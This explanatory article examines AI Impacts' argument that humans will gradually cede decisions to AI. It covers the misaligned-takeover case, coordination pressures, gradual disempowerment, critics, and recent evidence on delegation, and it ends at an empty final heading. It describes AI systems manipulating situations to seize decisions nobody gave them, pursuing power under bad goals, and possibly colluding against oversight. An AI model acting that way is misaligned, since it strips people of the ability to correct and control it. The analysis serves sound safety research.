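# The AI Impacts argument that humans will gradually cede decisions to AI

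## What is AI Impacts' argument that humans will cede decisions to AI?

AI Impacts is a research project on the long-term effects of advanced artificial intelligence. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2014. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Grace, the lead researcher, has a background in philosophy, economics and human ecology. The project writes for AI researchers, the philanthropists who fund them and policy-makers, and it publishes much of its work on a public wiki. Each page covers one question or body of evidence. AI Impacts intends the pages to change as disagreements come to light, so the argument described here exists in several wordings.

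In August 2024, Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out ten arguments on the wiki in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. They define an existential risk as a risk that humans go extinct or that something will "drastically limit human influence over the long-run future". The second half of that definition matters here because AI Impacts would count it as an existential catastrophe if people were alive, healthy and rich but had almost no say in how events go.

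The third argument on the list is one AI Impacts calls "loss of control via inferiority" (here, "the ceding argument"). According to this argument, people will hand most decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better, and humanity will lose control of its future as a result. Grace, Young and Hart discuss it more fully on a separate AI Impacts page, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). They also warn that the arguments on the list often describe the same events in different terms. The ceding argument overlaps most with the better-known case that AI systems with bad goals will seize control, so it helps to understand that case first.

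### The case for misaligned takeover

An AI system is misaligned if its goals conflict with what humans want, and a misaligned takeover occurs if such systems gain control of the future against human wishes. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) outlined the standard argument for existential risk from AI before listing the gaps she saw in it. The argument concerns "superhuman" systems, which are somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and it has three parts.

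Grace begins by claiming that any given superhuman system will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it will act to bring about particular outcomes across many circumstances. She gives three reasons. First, goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, because a system that can work out how to reach an objective saves its owner the trouble. Second, training may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends it to. Third, according to "coherence arguments", a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them consistent, so a mildly goal-directed system might become more strongly goal-directed over time.

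The argument's next claim is that the outcomes these systems want will be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human goals precisely, and a system with almost human values might still create a future worth almost nothing. Most goals give a system some reason to want control of everything that could help or hinder it. Harmful goals are also easy to find and can be useful for a while. Grace gives the example of an AI system whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well until it had gathered enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly hurt society. Even if people settled on a good goal, they have no known procedure for giving it to a powerful system, and training may leave the system with a different one.

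Finally, the systems win. This might happen rapidly, because they are exceptionally good at strategy and at designing technology, or because AI repeatedly improves itself in an "intelligence explosion". It might also happen gradually, as their greater intelligence lets them gather power and resources more easily than humans can.

AI Impacts' wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, last edited in September 2024, uses the same three-part form. It adds an explicit assumption that nobody makes a special effort to reduce the risk, so it describes what happens by default. Its purpose is to help people decide whether to make that effort.

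The gradual version of the takeover case can look a lot like the ceding argument, because in both, AI systems gain more and more influence over a long period, with no single moment of defeat. But in a takeover, AI systems gather power in pursuit of goals that are bad for humans. Most of the ceding argument assumes only that people notice that a machine decides better than they do, and act on that. The argument has no premise about AI systems' goals.

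### The five steps

On its own wiki page, in the version of 9 August 2024, the ceding argument runs as follows, in plain words:

1. AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. People therefore give most decisions to AI systems, where competence matters.
3. AI systems can often also make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they decide well enough to manipulate the situation.
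4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future.
5. If humans do not control the future, it will be bad according to human values.

The second step is delegation, which here means people or organisations choosing to let an AI system make a decision. AI Impacts uses driving as an example. Human control of a car may soon become a disadvantage and then a rarity, and the same pattern may continue "across all applications of human judgment". The proviso about competence exempts some choices, such as what to cook or whom to marry, because the person deciding may not care whether a machine would choose better. AI Impacts doesn't say how many decisions are exempt or how much influence they have.

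The wiki's list of arguments illustrates the fourth step with the coronation of Henry VI, who became king of England as a baby. A child monarch has official power but can find it hard to act in his own interests, because his advisers are so much more competent than he is. AI Impacts suggests that humans surrounded by advanced AI may be in a similar position. The car example shows why people would hand over a task, but its passenger still picks the destination, whereas the child king shows how someone can keep the formal right to decide and lose actual control. However, Henry did not hand over his decisions, and he never had the competence to make them.

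The third step differs from the rest of the argument because it concerns AI systems taking decisions away from people, not people ceding them. If AI systems make decisions that nobody gave them, by arranging matters so that the choice falls to them, then people have not delegated anything. The step still helps the argument meet an objection. Delegation is voluntary, so someone could object that people will simply keep the important decisions for themselves, but a sufficiently capable system could get hold of those decisions anyway. However, a system that can take a decision will not necessarily do so, and expecting that it will means assuming it is inclined to. That brings back a premise about what AI systems are trying to do, which is the most disputed part of the takeover case and which the rest of the ceding argument does not need.

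Four days later, on 13 August, Grace and Young (2024) presented the list on the AI Impacts blog in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Their four-step version omits that step and goes straight from delegation to loss of control. The wiki's own list, last edited on 15 August, has the same four steps. Grace and Young don't explain the cut, and it may only be compression, since both texts are summaries. The four-step version is more purely an argument about ceding decisions, because in it AI systems make only the decisions that people hand to them.

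### How the wording changed

An early form of the argument appears in a short paragraph of AI Impacts' February 2023 wiki page *Will malign AI agents control the future?* ("malign" was the project's older word for misaligned). It is one of four arguments there for expecting malign AI agents to take over. It holds that because AI will be much faster and more competent than humans, either humans will have to cede most decisions to AI, since waiting for humans would be such a disadvantage, or AI will take those decisions "if it wants", since humans will be too weak to prevent it. AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* still used this wording in July 2024, although a newer version was already on the wiki.

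The newer one appears in an earlier draft of the list, from June 2024, also titled AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. That draft gives the ceding argument its own entry, with five steps. But the argument was never fully separated from the takeover case. In September 2024, Grace grouped inferiority with the arguments about "bad new agents" when she reported on a small poll of the American public about the arguments, in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

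| Version | Steps | Can AI take decisions? | Forms of AI superiority | How bad is losing control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, February 2023 | One paragraph | Yes, "if it wants" | Speed and competence | Not necessarily bad, but a very bad sign |
| AI Impacts, June 2024 | Five | Yes | Eight listed | A high chance that the future is bad |
| AI Impacts, 9 August 2024 | Five | Yes | Quality of thought, cheapness, speed | The future will be bad |
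| Grace and Young, 13 August 2024 | Four | Not mentioned | Competence only | The future will probably be bad |

The eight forms of superiority in the June draft are quality of thought, speed, number, ease of copying, coordination, transparency, freedom from permanent death, and a catch-all for other advantages. Several of these would make AI systems powerful as a group without giving anyone much reason to consult one. Software's inability to die, for example, gives a hospital no reason to let it make staffing decisions. The three forms on the August page are quality, cost and speed. These are closer to what a person weighs when deciding whether to use a service, so the change shifts the argument towards delegation.

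The August version adds cheapness as a reason to delegate, which fits awkwardly with the first step because a cheap system need not be more competent. If price is enough to make people delegate, they might start long before AI decides better than the best humans, and they might accept slightly worse decisions for a large saving. Cheapness cannot replace competence in the third step, because a system that is merely cheap has no special ability to manipulate anybody. A version of the argument built on cheapness therefore has to rely only on people ceding decisions.

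The wiki also has a separate entry for "loss of control via speed", the argument that AI will make events move too fast for humans to make meaningful choices about them. This argument would apply even if humans remained the better judges. In June AI Impacts noted that one version of it, in which AI systems act much faster than the people they replace, is a form of the inferiority argument.

AI Impacts first wrote that losing control "isn't necessarily bad", became firmer in June that the outcome would be bad, dropped all hedging on 9 August and was back to "probably" by 13 August. AI Impacts doesn't explain in any version why a future outside human control would be bad, beyond the 2023 comment that it looks like a very bad sign. That is too little to support a flat "will be bad", so the hedged versions are easier to defend.

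Two smaller changes in the last step also affect what the argument claims. The wiki page describes a future that is bad "according to human values", while the blog describes one that is bad "for humans". A future in which people live in comfort while AI systems destroy every wild place on Earth might be fine for humans but terrible by the values many of them hold. The blog's last step also assumes that humans have *no* control, although the step before it says only that they *lose* control. Someone who thinks humans would keep a modest share of influence could accept every earlier step and still reject the conclusion.

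### What has to hold

In the 2024 versions, people delegate decisions to AI only because AI makes better ones. Rival firms, rival states and falling prices play no part in the numbered steps. The 2023 paragraph came closer to describing such pressure when it said that AI "must" decide because waiting for humans would be costly, but the later wording dropped that phrase. AI Impacts discusses these pressures on two companion pages, *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) and *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*. The ceding argument needs the arguments on those pages to explain why a person who saw a danger in delegating would do it anyway, since AI's competence explains only why people would want to delegate.

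The first step, that AI will become far better than humans at making decisions, is a forecast about technology. Someone who accepts it must still accept three more steps to reach the conclusion. Doubts about these steps compound, so a reader who gave each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones held, would give all three together a chance of about 51 per cent.

*Competence leads to delegation.* For the argument to work, people must respond to better machine judgment by using it for most of the decisions that matter. But good judgment is only one of the things people look for when they choose who decides. They may also want someone they can trust, blame, or vote out of office.

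The step from delegation to loss of control depends heavily on what "control of the future" means. A natural reading is humans' ability to steer long-run events towards what they want, but AI Impacts never defines the term precisely. Grace herself complained in 2022 that "control" was a vague concept in arguments of this kind. She added that it is not zero-sum, so one party can gain control without another losing it. If she is right, we cannot tell how much control humans have left just by counting the decisions AI systems make.

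*Loss of control is bad.* Humans have never steered the long-run future very deliberately, and some of what they value came about without anyone planning it. This step therefore needs an explanation of what would shape events in place of humans, and why the results would be worse. In the takeover case, the explanation is that the AI systems have bad goals. The four-step ceding argument includes no equivalent explanation.

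## Why would people hand decisions to AI, even if they saw a danger?

The ceding argument assumes that people will use AI systems because the systems make better decisions. Grace argued that someone can have good reason to use an AI system even if they value humanity's survival and believe that the system threatens it. She made this argument in August 2022, on AI Impacts' page about incentives to create AI systems that people know to be dangerous.

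Her page concerns misaligned systems, so part of the danger comes from the systems' goals. But the reasoning applies to any danger that many people create together, including one that comes from delegation itself.

### The $100 lawyer

Grace imagines a person choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. The person believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives, and that humanity is gradually losing power as resources move to systems like it. They care about this, but one legal case adds very little to the problem, and they don't want to pay thousands of dollars more to avoid so small a harm.

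The harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the one who makes the choice. Grace doesn't put a figure on it, so the numbers here are illustrative, apart from the two fees. Suppose a billion people face the same choice, and each would pay $20,000 to avoid a disaster. Each person who picks the AI lawyer adds one billionth to the chance of that disaster.

| Who refuses the AI lawyer? | Extra cost to each refuser | Value of the added safety to each refuser | Net result for each refuser |
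|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $9,900 | $0.00002 | Loses about $9,900 |
| Everyone | $9,900 | $20,000 | Gains $10,100 |

If everybody picks the AI lawyer, the disaster is certain. But refusing alone costs a person $9,900 and gains them safety worth only two thousandths of a cent. This is a coordination problem because the AI lawyer is each person's best individual choice, yet everyone ends up worse off when they all choose it.

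A single refusal gives $0.00002 worth of safety to each of a billion people, or $20,000 in total, which is about twice what it costs. Someone who cared about strangers half as much as about themselves would pay for the human lawyer. Grace doesn't expect such generosity to be common, because people rarely send much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it.

Even generous people may use a dangerous AI if they expect most others to use it. Suppose instead that disaster happens only if at least half of the billion buyers choose the AI lawyer. Someone who expects 90 per cent of the others to choose it will not expect to prevent the disaster by refusing, so they may as well save the $9,900. Grace concludes that people who would never deploy a dangerous system if the decision were theirs alone can have reason to deploy it when many others are deciding too.

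In her other example, a person faces a much more important choice, whether to deploy the largest AI model yet or try to call off the project. They believe models become a threat to humanity at some size, and they think there is a 1 per cent chance that this one is big enough. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their career, so a 1 per cent risk to that future matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would damage their career more than that. Everyone else would bear the same risk from deployment without the benefit to their own careers.

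Grace thinks such situations would be common, partly because the harm may be decades away and people care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. An AI system that aggressively mines coal, for instance, might suit a coal company for years before it controlled enough resources to do real damage. But a delay of decades gives people time to pass laws. With the numbers above, a $10,000 tax on each AI lawyer would make the human lawyer cheaper and leave everyone better off. Grace explains why individuals wouldn't stop by themselves, but not why governments would fail to stop them.

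### Pressure from competitors

A client loses money by insisting on a human lawyer, and a law firm that does the same may lose its clients. AI Impacts discusses this kind of pressure on its 2024 page about destructive multi-agent dynamics, where competition forces people into practices none of them want. For example, a company might prefer a safer pesticide, but if it costs more, customers may buy from a seller who uses the dangerous one.

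AI could make competition harsher. Shoppers don't compare prices very closely now, so companies have some room to treat their workers well. If AI tools compared every price, only the cheapest sellers might survive, and many workers would suffer so that shoppers could save a little. AI agents might also do some tasks so cheaply that nobody could compete without using them. Jan Kulveit and co-authors, who argued in 2025 that humans will gradually lose influence as AI replaces them, claim that competition displaces those who resist handing decisions to AI.

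AI Impacts also suggests that AI might ease some contests, because rivals compete hardest when they are unsure who is ahead, and better information could show them. It isn't obvious whether AI would ease competition more than it intensifies it. AI Impacts also knows of no case in which this kind of competition led to an existential catastrophe. That is a good reason to doubt that competition alone will ruin the future, but it matters less for the delegation step, which requires only that rivals push each other into using AI, and competition has often pushed firms to do things they disliked.

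### Trust, tools and room for improvement

Among several things that could slow delegation, Grace's 2022 essay lists the fact that AI systems make untrustworthy employees. People don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. A slightly misaligned system does a worse job, and even a well-aligned one is costly to use if nobody can check its alignment. The client with the $100 lawyer might have to pay a person, say, $3,000 to read everything it writes. The client would still save $6,900, and Grace accepts that a large enough advantage could outweigh the lack of trust.

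Distrust also protects users better than it protects society. A client who worries about losing in court has a reason to avoid an unreliable AI lawyer, but no similar reason to avoid one that serves them well while adding to a danger everyone shares. Grace similarly argues that users will avoid AI systems that pursue goals so zealously that they cause the user trouble, but will probably still choose more zealous systems than would be best for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

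AI agents compete with people who have AI tools. An AI artist would make pictures far faster than a human of 2015, Grace wrote, but perhaps hardly faster than a human of late 2022 with an image generator. An agent does have some advantages over a person with tools, because it can consider the final goal at every stage of a task and doesn't have to stop to use a tool. But stopping matters mostly for quick, minor tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone can use a calculator before making a big financial decision. If the gap is small for important decisions, there is less pressure to cede them, and governments could more easily offset that pressure by subsidising human involvement.

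There may also be limits to how much better a decision can get. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and forks are already about as good as they can be. Grace guesses that most important tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but she calls this an open question. In a legal dispute, a better lawyer always helps if the other side's lawyer stays the same, so each side has a reason to switch to AI. Once both sides have excellent AI lawyers, the results may be much as before, so people could cede decisions without gaining much.

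### The case that people will keep control

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton University team studying how to evaluate AI agents, and Sayash Kapoor think that people and organisations will stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they accept that AI may keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, and think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring too much power.

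They expect organisations to audit AI systems, monitor them for unusual behaviour, limit what they can access and build in automatic cut-offs, rather than have people approve every decision. Requiring approval each time would remove most of the benefit of automation, so the person would either approve decisions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them.

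Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason companies keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Where companies can push the costs of poor safety onto others, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation. They note that American meatpackers, steamboat operators and airlines all once competed at the expense of safety, and argue that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs. In their modern example, self-driving cars, Cruise deployed more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results, and fell behind partly because it lost its licence.

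These examples all involve harm that people can see and trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulation has worked less well for social media, where it is hard to show what caused the harm and regulators have been slow to act. The danger in the ceding argument looks more like social media than like car crashes, because each delegated decision might turn out well, leaving no accident to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where deciding more slowly than an enemy could be especially dangerous.

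Narayanan (2026) updated the case in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July. His team had tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might do the same 70 per cent of tasks correctly every time, so that a company can safely give it those tasks, or it might have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, which makes it hard to use without supervision. He argued that for now no agent can be general-purpose, automated and trusted with high stakes all at once.

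Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. He expects people using AI to compete against AI systems acting alone, and he thinks society can ensure that the people win. But he said that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned, and that avoiding it would take difficult political work. His view is less reassuring than the 2025 essay's confidence in market forces, because it implies that people could fail to keep control.

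In a September 2026 note, Narayanan added that delegating tasks is different from automating a whole process. He expects people to keep the work between tasks, which is hard to specify, and he considers the resulting human bottleneck essential for staying in control. He thinks this could fail if AI systems improved themselves with no people involved, and he suggests that regulators focus on that.

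### Evidence on competence

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. The model proposed an experiment in words, a separate AI coding agent carried it out, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Each of the eight tasks had a limit of 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

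Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The price gap is smaller than the one between Grace's lawyers, but here the cheaper option also did better work. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

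This is strong evidence that AI can make some expert decisions better than experts do, but it doesn't settle Grace's point about tools. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so they didn't test the model against people with comparable AI help. The tasks also had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Someone else had also already chosen the problems, and choosing problems is an important part of a researcher's judgment.

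Hurricane forecasting had room for useful improvement, even though nobody can forecast a hurricane a year ahead. In 2022, Grace gave weather as an example of a task where AI probably couldn't see much further ahead than humans, because weather is chaotic. Narayanan made a similar point in his keynote, adding that a surprising number of tasks are already close to such limits. A month later, Google DeepMind published results showing that its model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October, conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, as Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

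### Evidence on delegation

People still make the official hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, but its specialists decide which models best fit a storm and how to blend them. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, told the news agency AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. Specialists also look at live data from aircraft and satellites, he said.

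DeepMind's model hasn't replaced the specialists, although Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert who has advised the centre, told Meszaros that it was by far the best computer model forecasters had ever seen. He was comparing it with other computer models, so his praise doesn't show whether the specialists still improve the forecasts. The centre is a public agency, and no rival will take over its warnings if it is slow to delegate.

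Anthropic does have rivals, and it delegates much more. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 its AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead, much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reported that the company said in September that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. Narayanan noted that none of this work had yet reached the highest of Anthropic's levels of automation.

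Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies to coordinate on slowing development. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if they did. This resembles the situation Grace described, in which people who see a danger carry on because stopping alone would achieve little. But an AI company is an unusual employer, and other firms may find it much harder to delegate so much to AI.

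Ordinary users don't seem to be handing more over to AI over time. Anthropic found that in November 2025, people collaborated with Claude in 52 per cent of conversations on its website and handed the task over in 45 per cent. The collaborative share had risen by five percentage points since the previous report.

Those figures don't show which decisions people hand over. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations on the same website from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on such a short scale.

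Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe cases of handing over moral judgments or personal decisions were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

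Delegation could still be common despite these low rates, because Sharma and colleagues didn't count help with technical or low-stakes tasks and don't treat deferring to AI as harmful in itself. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1 per cent for software development. Some users asked AI to write their romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. People sometimes hand over personal choices like these even though AI Impacts' proviso about competence seemed to exempt them.

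Users also seem to like handing decisions to AI. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more positive ratings than average, and they became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues aren't sure why. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the humans in those teams mostly pass along the AI's output, the teams could win work from everyone else while expressing values that aren't really their members' own. A person with AI tools would then be a much weaker safeguard than Grace and Narayanan suggest.

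## Would humans lose control if AI made most decisions, and would that be bad?

People already let software make many decisions for them without losing much control over their lives. AI Impacts raises this as an objection to its own argument. Software that is far better than people at a task doesn't generally seem to disempower them, even if it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. Grace and Young also object that a company is more competent than any one of its customers but doesn't overpower them. People could handle AI systems similarly, by tracking which ones are trustworthy and making them compete for users.

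### When delegation costs people control

A route planner illustrates the software objection. On a drive across a city, it might choose the way at 50 junctions while the driver chooses only the destination. By a simple count, the software makes 98 per cent of the decisions, but all of them are means to the end the driver chose. The driver may even have gained control, since they can now reach places they could not have found alone. AI systems could therefore make most decisions without humans losing control of anything important.

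A driver following navigation directions stays in control because they choose the destination, can tell whether they arrived on time, and can ignore a turn and lose only a few minutes. Delegating decisions to AI could turn into loss of control if people could no longer set the goals, judge the decisions, or take them back without losing too much.

Decisions are hard to judge when their results take decades to appear, or when the person judging knows far less than the one deciding. AI Impacts quotes an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, in which an eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and many adults apply to run it for him. He can't tell from interviews, work trials or references who has his interests at heart, because a dishonest applicant can look good in all of them. The danger in this story is applicants with bad motives, so it supports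 the takeover case at least as well as the ceding argument. But the child would also struggle to spot an honest manager who was making poor decisions.

Taking decisions back from AI can also become too damaging or too difficult. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems. The share price plummets because the AI had a far better strategy. Government officials may not understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change what those systems do. Both groups still have the formal right to decide, like the child king in AI Impacts' illustration.

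Taking decisions back from AI may get harder over time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more. People then lose the expertise and standing they would need to contest what AI systems decide. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic means of ever getting their influence back, so dependence or temporary delegation alone doesn't qualify. That is a sensible standard for an existential risk, which concerns the long-run future. A century of bad government by AI would be terrible, but if people could end it, they would still have a say in what came next.

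Goals are harder to separate from means than in the route planner example. An assistant asked to "plan a good weekend" picks the destination as well as the route, and an AI system told to run a company well has to decide most of what "well" means. AI may also change what people want. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make increasingly addictive content, which could eventually shape how people vote.

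Competition between AI systems would help with some of this, because users can switch to another AI accountant if theirs keeps making mistakes. Switching may improve how the systems behave, but it doesn't return any decisions to people. Competition also works badly when users can't judge quality, and it offers little protection if all the rival systems share a flaw or cooperate with each other.

Grace doubts that greater competence alone puts anyone in charge. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage far short of domination. Money, allies, social standing and legal rights also bring power, and AI systems may have few of these. They probably won't receive wages, since they don't need pay to motivate them, so the proceeds of their work would go to their human owners. These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems would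 gain power by themselves, but they are weaker objections to the argument that people will cede power to them. Grace herself imagines AI systems that own nothing and can't vote, but speak so movingly that people may choose to hand them power.

### The corporation parallel

In her 2022 essay, Grace questioned the whole argument that AI will take over by rewriting it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations are also goal-directed, nobody knows how to give one exactly the right goal, and they are far more intelligent than individual humans. By the same reasoning, they should gradually take control of the future and make it terrible by human standards.

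The rewritten argument points to real problems with corporations, but people don't generally think that corporations will destroy humanity's future. Grace concludes that the original argument seems to prove too much. Someone could answer that corporations are safe because they consist of humans who can restrain them, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough to be dangerous. In that case, she says, anyone making the argument about AI has to mention these differences and show that they matter.

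Two defenders of the takeover case have replied that corporations, unlike AI, have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A corporation contains relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and struggle to coordinate. AI developers, however, will keep building more capable systems because people want difficult things done, such as preventing all diseases. Competition makes some tasks harder still. If one political party has an AI system that is superb at placing election adverts, the other party needs one that can beat it. The defenders therefore think that AI will eventually become capable enough to overpower humanity.

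One rejoinder is that this threshold rises as the rest of the world becomes more capable. A soldier with a modern weapon can defeat far more unarmed people than a soldier with a sword could, but still can't conquer a country alone, because everyone else's weapons and organisation have improved as well. Similarly, an AI system that could have taken over the world of 2022 might fail in a later world where people have more experience of controlling AI and can use other AI systems for defence.

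The disagreement then depends on whether defences will keep up, and whether AI systems will check one another or collude. The argument's defenders expect AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it. Jaffe and Sherburn measured rapid gains in AI research, which somewhat supports this view. But people can also use better models for defence, so fast progress alone doesn't settle whether defences will keep up.

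The ceding argument depends less on any such threshold, and the humans inside a corporation matter more to it than the corporation's size. People make a company's decisions, employees can refuse to carry out an order, and shareholders can replace the managers. If AI systems did all of these jobs, the company would no longer have people who could restrain it, and we could infer little about its behavior from today's corporations.

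### What if institutions stop needing people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to economies, cultures and states. It argues that these systems have served people fairly well because the systems needed people to function. People steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think the less visible influence people have through being needed matters more. Firms need workers and customers, armies need soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread them.

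In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the buyers earn money from their own work. AI could break this link between work and spending by doing the work more cheaply than people can. Past machines mostly took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones, but AI may be able to do those too.

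AI Impacts' argument doesn't explain what would shape events in place of humans. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would be the incentives institutions already have, such as to grow and outcompete others. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while the economy as a whole moved away from what people want.

Citizens might lose influence over the state if it no longer depended on them. Governments have had a reason to educate people and extend political rights because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would get most of their tax revenue from AI profits and have less reason to keep their citizens productive or satisfied.

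Citizens could lose bargaining power if the state relied less on taxing them. Suppose a state gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike that halved both would cost it 40 per cent of its revenue. If only 10 per cent came from those taxes, and AI systems kept working, the same strike would cost it 5 per cent.

Citizens would still be able to vote. But politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is. AI could also replace many police officers and soldiers, who can now refuse to fire on a crowd. And it could help a government predict and prevent protests.

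Governments might tax AI profits and give the money to people who had lost their wages. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could make the political problem worse, because people who had already lost their economic influence over the state would then depend on it for money. They make a similar point about culture, where a government with the power to protect people from harmful AI content would also have more power over what they can see and say.

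The main real-world comparison is with "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. These states depend less on their citizens and can use their wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison is useful evidence that sources of revenue affect politics, but it doesn't show that every state would respond the same way. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily, so it isn't a clean test of what happens when a state doesn't need their money. Oil states also still need people to run their ministries and security forces. A state that used AI for those jobs as well would have no historical precedent.

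### What the critics dispute

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that scenarios like this leave out most of the ways societies resist change. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues use feedback loops only to make the danger grow, when people who notice a danger may also organise against it. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' beliefs can bring down a bank even if its finances are sound. What people believe about AI could similarly change its course before the predicted harm arrives.

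Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to fail. They think companies that profit from AI will use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which will make them richer still. This is plausible, but it needs evidence about how strong each side would be. Even if Jedlička's objection is right, the outcome might not be good, since he thinks AI could provoke major social conflict.

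Other critics find the steps from lost wages to lost control too vague. They argue that if humans own the AI systems, the profits go to humans, and owners could replace a system that did something terrible. Politicians could also win votes by opposing an economy that served machines while voters went hungry. These critics think it more likely that a few people will end up with power than that all humans will lose it.

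The tax example supports them to some extent. A government that can ignore its citizens may still have human rulers who know what they want. That would be a disaster for most people, but it wouldn't by itself mean that humanity had lost control to AI. For that to happen, the rulers and owners would also have to lose control of the systems they used. Kulveit and colleagues give some reasons to expect this, such as AI work becoming too fast, extensive and complex for humans to oversee. Competition could also keep an owner who understood the problem from fixing it.

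Another objection is that AI might manage people's affairs well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better on all counts. Handing over decisions might then increase people's effective control of their situation, and refusing could be a grave mistake. For instance, a government that insisted on human judgment during a pandemic might lose many lives that a better decision-maker would have saved.

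80,000 Hours accepts that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with happy people living under benevolent AI systems. It worries that people might hand over control unintentionally, in a way few of them would endorse. The case for handing over control also depends on the AI systems being aligned, which the people who rely on them may struggle to check. If people kept a workable way to take decisions back, they could enjoy most of the benefits and still correct mistakes.

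### Would it be bad to lose control?

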